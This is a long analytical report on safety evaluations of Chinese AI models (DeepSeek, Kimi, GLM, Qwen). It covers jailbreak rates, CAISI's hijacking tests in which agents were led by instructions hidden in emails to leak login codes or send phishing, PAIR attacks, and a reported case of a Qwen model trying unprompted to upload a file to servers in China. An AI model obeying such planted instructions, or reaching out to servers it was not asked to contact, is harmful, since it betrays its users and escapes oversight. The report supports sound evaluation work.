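DeepSeek then translated the test into 50 languages, using only a sample of the questions for less common languages, for 9,330 questions in total. It scored the models out of 100, giving full credit for safe answers and most of the credit for refusals. R1 scored 85.9 with the risk control system and 74.2 without it, compared with 88.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75.2 for GPT-4o. R1 scored at least 60 in every language. These results support Guo and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o on plain questions.

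### Jailbreaks and downloaded copies

The comparison with GPT-4o no longer holds when the models are jailbroken. DeepSeek randomly paired its own test questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 and measured how the models' answers changed. The table gives percentages of all answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks | Refusals under jailbreaks |
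|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without risk control | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without risk control | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |

Without the risk control system, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time, more than twice the rate of any other model. With the system, the rate was 4.3 per cent, lower than for any of the American models. DeepSeek's figures therefore broadly support Cisco's finding for R1's weights, and they also suggest that DeepSeek's own service was much harder to attack by September 2025. They don't show how well the service resisted attacks in January, because DeepSeek did not say when it ran this test or introduced the system.

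The comparison with American models puts R1's weights at a slight disadvantage, because it sets R1 without risk control against results that DeepSeek treated as including whatever filters other companies use. But this doesn't explain the difference between R1 and V3, which was built on the same base model and which DeepSeek also tested without its filters. V3's rate of unsafe answers under attack was 36.4 per cent.

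DeepSeek acknowledged that open-source models "face more severe jailbreak security challenges" than closed ones because copies that people run themselves lack a risk control system. It advised developers who build on these models to add one. Guo and colleagues also warned that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability made such plans more workable. They added that further training by users could weaken its protections.

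The advice is useful for an honest business that runs a public chatbot. It does not stop someone who downloads R1 to misuse it, since that person would have no reason to install a filter. Open weights also do not fully explain R1's score. Qwen2.5 has open weights too, and its rate of unsafe answers under attack, 29.7 per cent, was almost the same as GPT-4o's. Something about R1 in particular made it easy to attack. The most likely causes are its reasoning and the training that produced it, which would fit Cisco's guess, but DeepSeek did not run an experiment to test this.

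### Did DeepSeek test R1 before releasing it?

The public record can easily give the impression that DeepSeek released R1 without any safety testing, and the case is often summarized that way. For example, the MIT AI Agent Index's entry on *DeepSeek-V3*, which DeepSeek announced a month before R1, lists the developer's safety evaluations as "None", but an outside index can only list tests that its compilers know about.

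There are several reasons to think DeepSeek did some testing. Its launch paper compared R1's accuracy with and without safety training, so someone at the company had looked at how that training affected refusals. The training used a reward model, a system that scores responses, so DeepSeek was at least grading R1's output for safety during training. Chinese rules also required companies to assess the content safety of public chatbots and to repeat the assessment after any important update. DeepSeek added R1 to its existing chatbot as an option users could turn on with a button. It would be odd not to count that as an important update, though the decision was DeepSeek's. If the company followed the rules, it had an internal report on R1's answers that it never published.

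In early September 2025, about two weeks before the *Nature* article, DeepSeek published a document on how it trains its models. Chow reported in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the disclosure came as Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry. DeepSeek said it runs safety assessments and red-team tests, has internal risk-management systems, and adds special safety data in the later part of training. It gave no results or dates and did not name the models it had tested, so the document doesn't show what DeepSeek did before releasing R1.

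The *Nature* evaluation also doesn't establish whether DeepSeek tested R1's safety before release, and parts of it were certainly done afterward. DeepSeek copied the scores for four of the six public benchmarks from an independent leaderboard in April 2025. It also compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic did not release until late February. DeepSeek may have written its own test questions and tried them on R1 before January, but it did not claim to have done so.

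DeepSeek most likely ran some content-safety tests before the launch, with an emphasis on what Chinese regulators check, and kept the results to itself. There is no public evidence that it ran a dangerous-capability evaluation, or that a bad result on any safety test could have delayed the release. Either DeepSeek had the jailbreak figures in January and released the weights knowing that most attacks would work, or it learned about the weakness only when it could no longer recall the model.

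### Risks that DeepSeek did not evaluate

Even the *Nature* evaluation tests only what R1 will say. DeepSeek's own test includes cybercrime as a subject, with 40 questions across the two languages, but the grader only judged whether each answer was safe and did not run any code or try to break into a computer. Chemical and biological weapons are not among the 28 subjects. The risk control system's rules prohibit advice on making "controlled biochemicals", but a filtering rule does not measure whether the model can give such advice.

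This gap is strange given what Guo and colleagues wrote about explosives. They believed that better reasoning made R1's dangerous plans more workable, and a dangerous-capability evaluation could have tested that claim. For instance, experts could have compared R1's plans with V3's, or checked whether beginners got further with R1 than with a search engine. DeepSeek reported no such tests. The US government's testing body, CAISI, later included R1 in an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks.

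DeepSeek did not test for loss of control either. Its evaluation has no questions about whether R1 would deceive users, resist correction or behave differently when it seemed to be under observation. This omission is easier to defend because R1 could not use tools such as search engines, which limited what it could do without a person's help. The same defence would not work for later models that carry out long tasks on their own.

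The September document on training has a similar gap. Its list of misuse risks covers privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination, but not cyberattacks or weapons. DeepSeek also said it filtered its training data to remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright violations. It did not mention removing material on biological or chemical weapons, a step that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommended that same month.

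For an open-weight model, the most important missing test may be of retraining. Guo and colleagues warned that users could weaken R1's protections by training it further, but they did not measure how much training this would take or how unsafe the result would be. The safety tables also have no results for the other seven models that DeepSeek released with R1. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, so far more people have the hardware to run it.

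## The US government's tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek's own safety results appeared in *Nature*, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than American models. These findings are well supported for downloaded copies, but they are weak evidence about DeepSeek's own service and about other Chinese developers. CAISI published them together with results on price, popularity and political bias, and the US Commerce Secretary presented all of the results as proof of American dominance. CAISI has since assessed five more Chinese models, and its recent work focuses on cyberattacks.

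### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI compared R1, an updated version called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance. The most important safety results came from tests of hijacking and jailbreaking.

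Hijacking is an attack on AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, as NIST explains. For example, someone might ask an agent to summarize their inbox, and one of the emails might tell it to forward the latest login code to a stranger. CAISI ran its tests in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those built on US frontier models.

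A ratio of 12 could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 60 against 5, so the rates for particular attacks are more informative. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for US models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts and the leading US model did so in none. Most of these attacks failed against DeepSeek's models, but few people would trust an assistant with their email if it followed an attacker's instructions a third of the time.

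CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and not, as in hijacking, the victim. It sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the US reference models. Ticong gives similar figures for requests about phishing, malware and other restricted subjects, with ranges of 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12 per cent for the American ones.

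CAISI also asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that it attributed to the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the US models, though the rates were low for all of them. In one dataset, V3.1 repeated such claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for US models.

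### Downloaded weights and hosted services

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's service. It could not do the same with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private, so it presumably tested those models with some of their makers' filters in place. It did so in 2026, when it compared Chinese weights with no added filters to the publicly available versions of US models.

This difference matters a great deal for jailbreaks. In DeepSeek's own tests, most jailbreaks of R1 worked without the company's filters and very few worked with them. CAISI's figure of 94 per cent is therefore believable for downloaded copies but can't be applied to DeepSeek's app. The app may still have been unsafe. *Security Stress Test*, a later study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported success rates of 98 to 100 per cent for attacks through DeepSeek's official API.

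Whether the comparison was fair depends on its purpose. A criminal can run DeepSeek's weights without filters but can't do that with GPT-5, so CAISI's method is a reasonable way to test which model is easier to misuse. But it is a poor measure of whether DeepSeek trained its model to refuse as carefully as OpenAI did, because filters may have produced some of the American models' refusals.

Filters like DeepSeek's might be less effective against hijacking, because DeepSeek's system began by checking the user's question for suspicious keywords, while a hijacker's instructions arrive in an email or document. The hijacking result might therefore apply to the hosted service too, but CAISI did not test that.

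Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* accuses NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China, and running the weights on one's own hardware, which does not. Hartford makes "uncensored" models and calls the evaluation a "hit piece", but is right about this distinction. CAISI's tests provide no evidence of backdoors or of spying by DeepSeek. The agents that leaked login details did so because simulated attackers had told them to.

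### Comparison models and private benchmarks

Hartford also objected that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, whose results might have shown that open models are generally less protected. This is overstated, since the comparison included gpt-oss, which has open weights. But it was the only open American model in the comparison, and NIST's announcement gives averages for the US models without a separate figure for gpt-oss, which Hartford considers very easy to jailbreak.

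DeepSeek's own data are better evidence on this point, because they include Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, which resisted jailbreaks far better than R1 did. Hartford suggests that DeepSeek spent less on safety training. That is plausible, and it would mean R1's weakness had more to do with resources than with haste. Neither CAISI's test nor Cisco's can show whether this explanation is right.

Another complaint was that CAISI had not tested early American models like GPT-3. That comparison would interest people studying the history of safety training, but it would not help a business choosing a model in 2025.

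The private benchmarks are a more serious problem because outsiders can't rerun them, although secrecy does keep developers from training on the questions. DeepSeek's own figures and the earlier Cisco test support the jailbreak result. The hijacking result depends more heavily on CAISI's own work, because DeepSeek's *Nature* evaluation did not cover agents.

### Cost, popularity and censorship

CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Hartford complained that the cost figure had no method behind it, but Daily Security Review reported that CAISI had explained why it paired these two models and had acknowledged the comparison's limits. The result is useful to someone buying one of these models in 2025, but it is not evidence about the safety of either.

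Popularity matters a little more, because a flaw in a widely used model affects more people. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. But downloads don't measure how serious the flaws are, and NIST's summary describes DeepSeek both as behind in adoption and as driving a rapid global rise in the use of Chinese models.

The mixing of purposes is clearest in the performance results. DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40 per cent of the hacking exercises in Cybench, and GPT-5 solved 74 per cent. NIST listed weakness in cyber tasks among DeepSeek's shortcomings. That weakness is a shortcoming in a contest between countries, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation a low hacking score is good news, and GPT-5 is the model that most needs strong safeguards.

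The censorship finding accurately describes the weights. CAISI ran them without DeepSeek's filters, so the political bias must come from the model itself. China's content-safety rules would lead one to expect this bias, and a developer that removed everything CAISI objected to might struggle to pass the Chinese assessment. Hartford pointed out that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, so the result doesn't show which country's models are more biased overall, and it isn't evidence about severe harm.

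### The Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary

CAISI deliberately included results on price, downloads and Communist Party narratives, which a body concerned only with severe harm would probably have left out. These results all fit its mandate. President Trump's *America's AI Action Plan* directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition and possible foreign influence.

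Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversees CAISI and re-established the former US AI Safety Institute under that name in June 2025. In NIST's announcement, he called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". He added that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Every foreign model CAISI evaluated came from DeepSeek, so it learned nothing about French models, or even about Alibaba's. Its results support a narrower warning that a business building an agent on DeepSeek's downloaded weights should add its own protections.

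Others used the evaluation in the same way. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies called the spread of Chinese models "Huawei on steroids".

None of this makes the measurements wrong. Officials chose the subject and wrote the headline, so readers have reason to be wary of both, but Lutnick's comments did not affect the share of malicious requests that R1-0528 answered.

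### Later evaluations

CAISI's later assessments were narrower, and no two covered quite the same ground.

| Model | Published | What CAISI measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | Capability, censorship, adoption | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost | About eight months behind, and often cheaper |
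| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards against cyber and biological misuse | Mixed safeguards, stronger than those of other Chinese open models |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Cyber capability, jointly with the UK | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | September 2026 | Cyber capability | Most cyber-capable open-weight model so far |

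CAISI did not report hijacking or jailbreak results for Kimi K2 Thinking. It repeated the political test, but in four languages and with more questions, so the scores can't be compared with those from September. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had no section on security or censorship. To estimate how far the model trailed, CAISI treated models like students and tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together from all the results. V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This gap implies that GPT-5.5 has a more than 90 per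 cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving.

CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed at the level of GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. This reversed the 2025 finding on cost, and the fact that CAISI published it is a reason to trust its measurements.

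#### GLM-5.2

CAISI resumed security testing in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), using a new private benchmark in which attackers try to hijack a model through emails, calendar events or documents. CAISI tried 31 public attacks and used the most effective ones for each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When a program developed new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones. The results show that not all Chinese models are easy to hijack, though they don't show that DeepSeek has improved, because the benchmark is new and Z.ai is a different developer.

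GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on V8, a component of the Chrome browser. These tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks in such cases. A security researcher might set the same tasks for good reasons, so a developer that blocked them all would also block defenders.

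GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the test measured the model's safeguards, not whether it could help make a weapon. CAISI also did not try to remove the model's refusals by altering its weights. Z.ai itself had reported no results on benchmarks for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

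#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Kimi K3 assessment came closest to a full dangerous-capability evaluation. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Unusually, outside test results were therefore available while Moonshot could still, in principle, have reconsidered the release.

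UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, K3 had to build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path to the goal, so real company networks should be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in either test.

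Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI said on 17 September that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, also ran their own simulated tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

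NIST lists no separate CAISI assessment of a model from Alibaba or MiniMax, although CAISI included one of Alibaba's Qwen models in its political test of Kimi K2 Thinking.

### How the framing affects what testers measure

CAISI reported no censorship results after December 2025 and no cost comparisons after May 2026. This may be because the models had become good enough at hacking to need urgent attention, which is a simpler explanation than CAISI losing interest in the contest. Governments outside the contest were also testing the models' hacking ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

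CAISI's presentation of its results still reflects this framing. Its 2026 assessments plot the best American models against the best Chinese ones over time. Like CAISI, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but presented this as a comparison between open-weight and closed models. The British comparison is more useful for anyone worried about misuse, because an American open-weight model with the same hacking ability could not be recalled either.

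The idea of a national AI race dominates in Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party open their November 2026 report by comparing Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. They cite the GLM-5.3 finding as evidence that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They also note that someone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. This problem comes from the model's open weights rather than its developer's nationality.

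CAISI's mandate has also kept the language of competition. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is CAISI's new name, lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the center's duties. Under the same mandate, the center is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus may help explain why its published findings on Chinese models include no tests for loss of control.

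## Alibaba's Qwen models

Many developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models, as Meinhardt and colleagues noted. CAISI has not assessed Qwen separately, so most public evidence about its safety comes from Alibaba itself and from small outside tests. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 gives results for dozens of benchmarks, but none for safety. Alibaba's most useful safety figures are in a report on Qwen3Guard, a separate filter product. In November 2026 Alibaba released a new flagship model without open weights and said it had removed data on attack skills from the training material. It is unclear whether Alibaba kept the weights closed for safety reasons.

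### The Qwen3 technical report

Alibaba's Qwen3 is a family of eight open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for the base models on 15 benchmarks and for the finished models on 23, covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, writing, tool use and languages. None of these benchmarks tests content safety or dangerous capabilities.

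Alibaba groups some of its Qwen3 benchmarks under the heading "Alignment Tasks". These measure how well the model follows instructions, how well it writes and how much people would like its answers. The heading could mislead readers who know the term from AI safety, where alignment usually means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended.

Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training data by educational value, subject, safety and other properties, and used the labels to choose what to train on. In describing this process, it did not explain what it counted as unsafe. In the last stage of training, Alibaba rewarded the flagship models on more than 20 kinds of task, aimed at five abilities such as following instructions and using tools. Harmlessness was not one of the five, whereas DeepSeek rewarded it in the last stage of R1's training.

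Qwen3's largest model did better than 98.2 per cent of human competitors on Codeforces, slightly ahead of R1, and scored highest among the models compared on a test of using software tools. These results made it, like R1, an obvious candidate for a hacking test.

Alibaba may well have tested more than it published, since the Interim Measures required it to assess the content safety of its public Qwen chatbot.

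### How Qwen3Guard classifies text

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard on 23 September 2025, six days after DeepSeek's evaluation appeared in *Nature*. In its launch post, Qwen (2025) described it as the family's first safety guardrail model. A guardrail model reads a user's message or a chatbot's answer and labels it, and other software can block whatever it flags. Qwen3Guard has open weights and comes in three sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters. One version classifies complete texts, and the other classifies an answer token by token as the chatbot writes it, so an operator can cut off a bad answer partway through.

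The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The third label is for text that some businesses would accept and others wouldn't. For example, an explanation of how to pick a lock might suit a locksmith's website but not a homework app. The filter treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

Qwen3Guard also sorts harmful text into nine categories. Instructions for making weapons count as violence, and hacking advice counts as non-violent crime. Other categories include self-harm, copyright violations, attempted jailbreaks and "politically sensitive topics", which the policy defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures.

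Alibaba trained the filter on more than 1.19 million examples, about 27 per cent of them in Chinese and 22 per cent in English. People labelled some examples, and several Qwen models voted on the labels for others. Some examples came in pairs, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the filter would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

To find controversial examples, Alibaba split the data in half and trained a strict filter and a lenient one on each half. It then ran each pair of filters on the other half and labelled text controversial when the two gave different results.

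### Qwen3Guard's scores

Alibaba compared Qwen3Guard with six other filters using F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful and a filter flags 120, of which 90 are harmful. Its precision is 75 per cent, its recall is 90 per cent, and its F1 score is about 82 out of 100.

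The table shows average F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version. The strict-mode averages are calculated from Alibaba's results for each benchmark.

| Texts | Best other filter | Qwen3Guard, published average | Qwen3Guard, strict mode throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 87.0 | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| English responses | 79.9 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Chinese prompts | 68.4 | 85.1 | 81.5 |
| Chinese responses | 63.0 | 87.1 | 85.9 |

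The published averages for Qwen3Guard are flattering because Alibaba used whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. A business has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers in advance. With strict mode on every benchmark, Qwen3Guard falls slightly behind the best competitor on English prompts, and loose mode does no better (86.3).

Qwen3Guard's lead in Chinese is much larger, but this partly depends on a political test that Alibaba wrote. Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on its prompts, and no other filter scored above 48.3. Without this test, Qwen3Guard's lead on Chinese prompts shrinks from about 17 points to about 5. The other filters' developers probably never tried to detect what Alibaba counts as politically harmful. A Chinese company has good reason to detect such content, since the official assessment includes automated checks for it.

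### Why a filter is not an evaluation

These scores measure how well Qwen3Guard classifies text, not how often Qwen models give harmful answers to dangerous requests or whether the attack code they write works. The next Qwen model could be twice as good at hacking, and Qwen3Guard's scores would stay the same.

The filter is also optional, so it doesn't stop people who download Qwen to misuse it. But an honest business can add it for free, which is more useful than DeepSeek's general advice to add one.

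However, Alibaba's report on the filter does include a safety test of a Qwen model. To show that Qwen3Guard could also help with training, the team used the filter's judgements to retrain Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models in the family. It gave the model 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, before and after the retraining. Two other models judged the answers, because a model trained on Qwen3Guard's judgements might learn to exploit its mistakes.

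Alibaba tried two ways of rewarding the model. The first gave it one point if Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and zero otherwise. The second used a helpfulness score, but gave −10 or lower for unsafe output and −5 or lower for a refusal. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-4B when it reasons before answering.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Score on hard science questions |
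|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 55.9 |
| Rewarded for safety only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 53.1 |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 51.2 |

The original model, which anyone could already download, failed on 41 to 56 per cent of the prompts, depending on the judge. Rewarding only safety made it refuse nearly everything. The second reward made it much safer without more refusals, though it lost almost five points on the science questions. Alibaba wrote that safety had risen from about 60 to over 97 per cent, but those figures come from one judge, WildGuard. The other judge still flagged one answer in six, so the improvement is less certain than Alibaba suggested.

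This test covered the content safety of one small model, so the 235-billion-parameter flagship might do better or worse. It shows that Alibaba had the tools to test Qwen3 for misuse and had found a large weakness by September 2025, about five months after releasing the weights. The result fits poorly with the same report's remark that safety-trained models "rarely generate unsafe output". That may be true of ordinary requests, but WildJailbreak includes prompts designed to get around refusals.

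### Outside tests of refusals

In DeepSeek's comparison, Qwen2.5 had been fairly hard to jailbreak. Researchers have since tested newer Qwen models, often only as a baseline for measuring a new safety technique. *REACT* (2026), a paper on steering a model's reasoning, tested the unmodified Qwen3-8B on 273 harmful prompts. In five runs, an automated judge rated 77 to 82 per cent of the answers safe. That is better than Alibaba's result for Qwen3-4B, but the models, prompts and judges were all different.

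*SafeRI* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B with PAIR, a method in which one AI model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. The attack worked on roughly a fifth of the HarmBench requests at the first attempt and on about a quarter within ten attempts. Cisco's attacks on R1 had all succeeded, but Cisco used a different attack program and a smaller sample, so the difference may be due as much to the attacks as to the models.

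These tests have the usual limitation of measuring willingness rather than ability. They also cover small models, which a university can run cheaply. Alibaba's 2026 flagships have 2.4 trillion parameters, and the refusal rate of a 9-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of how well the largest ones can hack.

### Political censorship and insecure code

Two companies published tests of Qwen in October 2026, and each was also offering a modified Qwen model that it said fixed the problem. anoni.net reviewed both sets of tests in *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) ("Measurements of Censorship and Code Gaps in China's Open-Weight Qwen Models") and had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team by 1 November.

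Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B political questions from an academic study, in Chinese. Another model judged that Qwen had censored 98 of its answers to 113 sensitive questions, or 86.7 per cent. After Interpretic edited Qwen's weights, the number fell to 4. Interpretic did not say which model judged the answers or whether people had checked the results.

Alibaba released these weights in August, and less than three months later a small company said it had removed almost all of the censorship. The edit is relevant to severe harm because refusals to help with weapons or malware might be just as easy to remove, though Interpretic did not test that.

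The other company, Hirundo, tested whether Qwen3-Coder writes less secure software for some customers than for others. It had the model repeatedly write the same web service with user accounts and private notes, changing only the sentence identifying the customer. It then ran ready-made attacks on each program. At least one attack worked on 70 per cent of the programs for a US defence contractor, compared with 59 per cent for a Chinese one. Nearly half the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's private notes, compared with about a third for a neutral customer.

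This would be a serious problem if it held up more widely, and no refusal test would detect it. But Hirundo tested only one model and, out of 11 tasks, chose the one with the clearest gap, which makes a chance difference more likely to look real. Hirundo also said it could not tell whether anyone had caused the gap on purpose.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, reported a different kind of problem. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes the result as rare. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst said Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Qwen may simply have learned this from example code that uses Alibaba's cloud storage. Either way, a business that lets Qwen act on its own would want to restrict the model's internet access.

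### The 2026 flagships

Alibaba's largest models, which have "Max" in their names, have mostly been closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted that the weights of top-tier Qwen models had been closed since late 2025. Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max at the beginning of August 2026. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it was the first Max model with downloadable weights, although the open version could handle only text.

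Alibaba (2026) promoted Qwen3.8-Max by citing its size, its rankings on two public leaderboards, and its skill at coding, research and long tasks. Fortune (2026) quoted a company blog post that said the model "self-evolves through feedback loops", for example by building software around itself that then upgrades itself. In 2024, TC260 had told Chinese companies to be cautious about AI that might modify itself. If Alibaba's description was more than marketing, the company had reason to test for loss of control before publishing the weights. It published them within about a week of the announcement.

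Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November, after a limited preview that began on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba kept the weights closed, returning to its usual practice after one open release. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) instead contrasted the closed release with earlier flagships.

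### Restrictions on misuse

Alibaba disclosed two measures against misuse when it launched Qwen4-Max. It kept training data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Jornal Económico's *Alibaba lança novo modelo de inteligência artificial com reforço da cibersegurança* (2026) described the aim of the filtering as eliminating offensive abilities.

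Filtering may not achieve that. Finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and attacking it, and a model that is good at coding may work out the remaining steps of an attack without having seen examples. Testers could check this by giving Qwen4-Max and Qwen3.8-Max the V8 tasks that CAISI gave Kimi K3 and seeing whether the newer model did worse. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the filtering shows that Alibaba took the risk seriously, but its effect on the risk is unknown.

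Filtering training data is meant to keep a model from learning something, while safety training usually teaches it to refuse. According to Stan, Alibaba filtered out data on cyberattacks but relied on safety training for weapons, where the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends filtering.

Stan links the changes to criticism of earlier Qwen models, including Cohere's test. But Cohere's result became public only 16 days before the preview of Qwen4-Max. Alibaba had almost certainly chosen the training data by then, so it must have had earlier reasons for the filtering.

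### Why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max

Press coverage of the launch reported the closed weights and the safety measures together. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026) described both in the context of global worry about AI security. The coverage does not report that Alibaba gave safety as its reason for closing the model.

Alibaba's past releases make safety an unlikely main reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. The company was already keeping its Max models closed in 2025, long before it announced these restrictions. It then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has as many parameters as Qwen4-Max, only three months before it withheld the newer model's weights. Filtering training data also protects downloaded copies, so if Alibaba trusted its filtering, it had a better safety case for opening Qwen4-Max than for opening Qwen3.8-Max.

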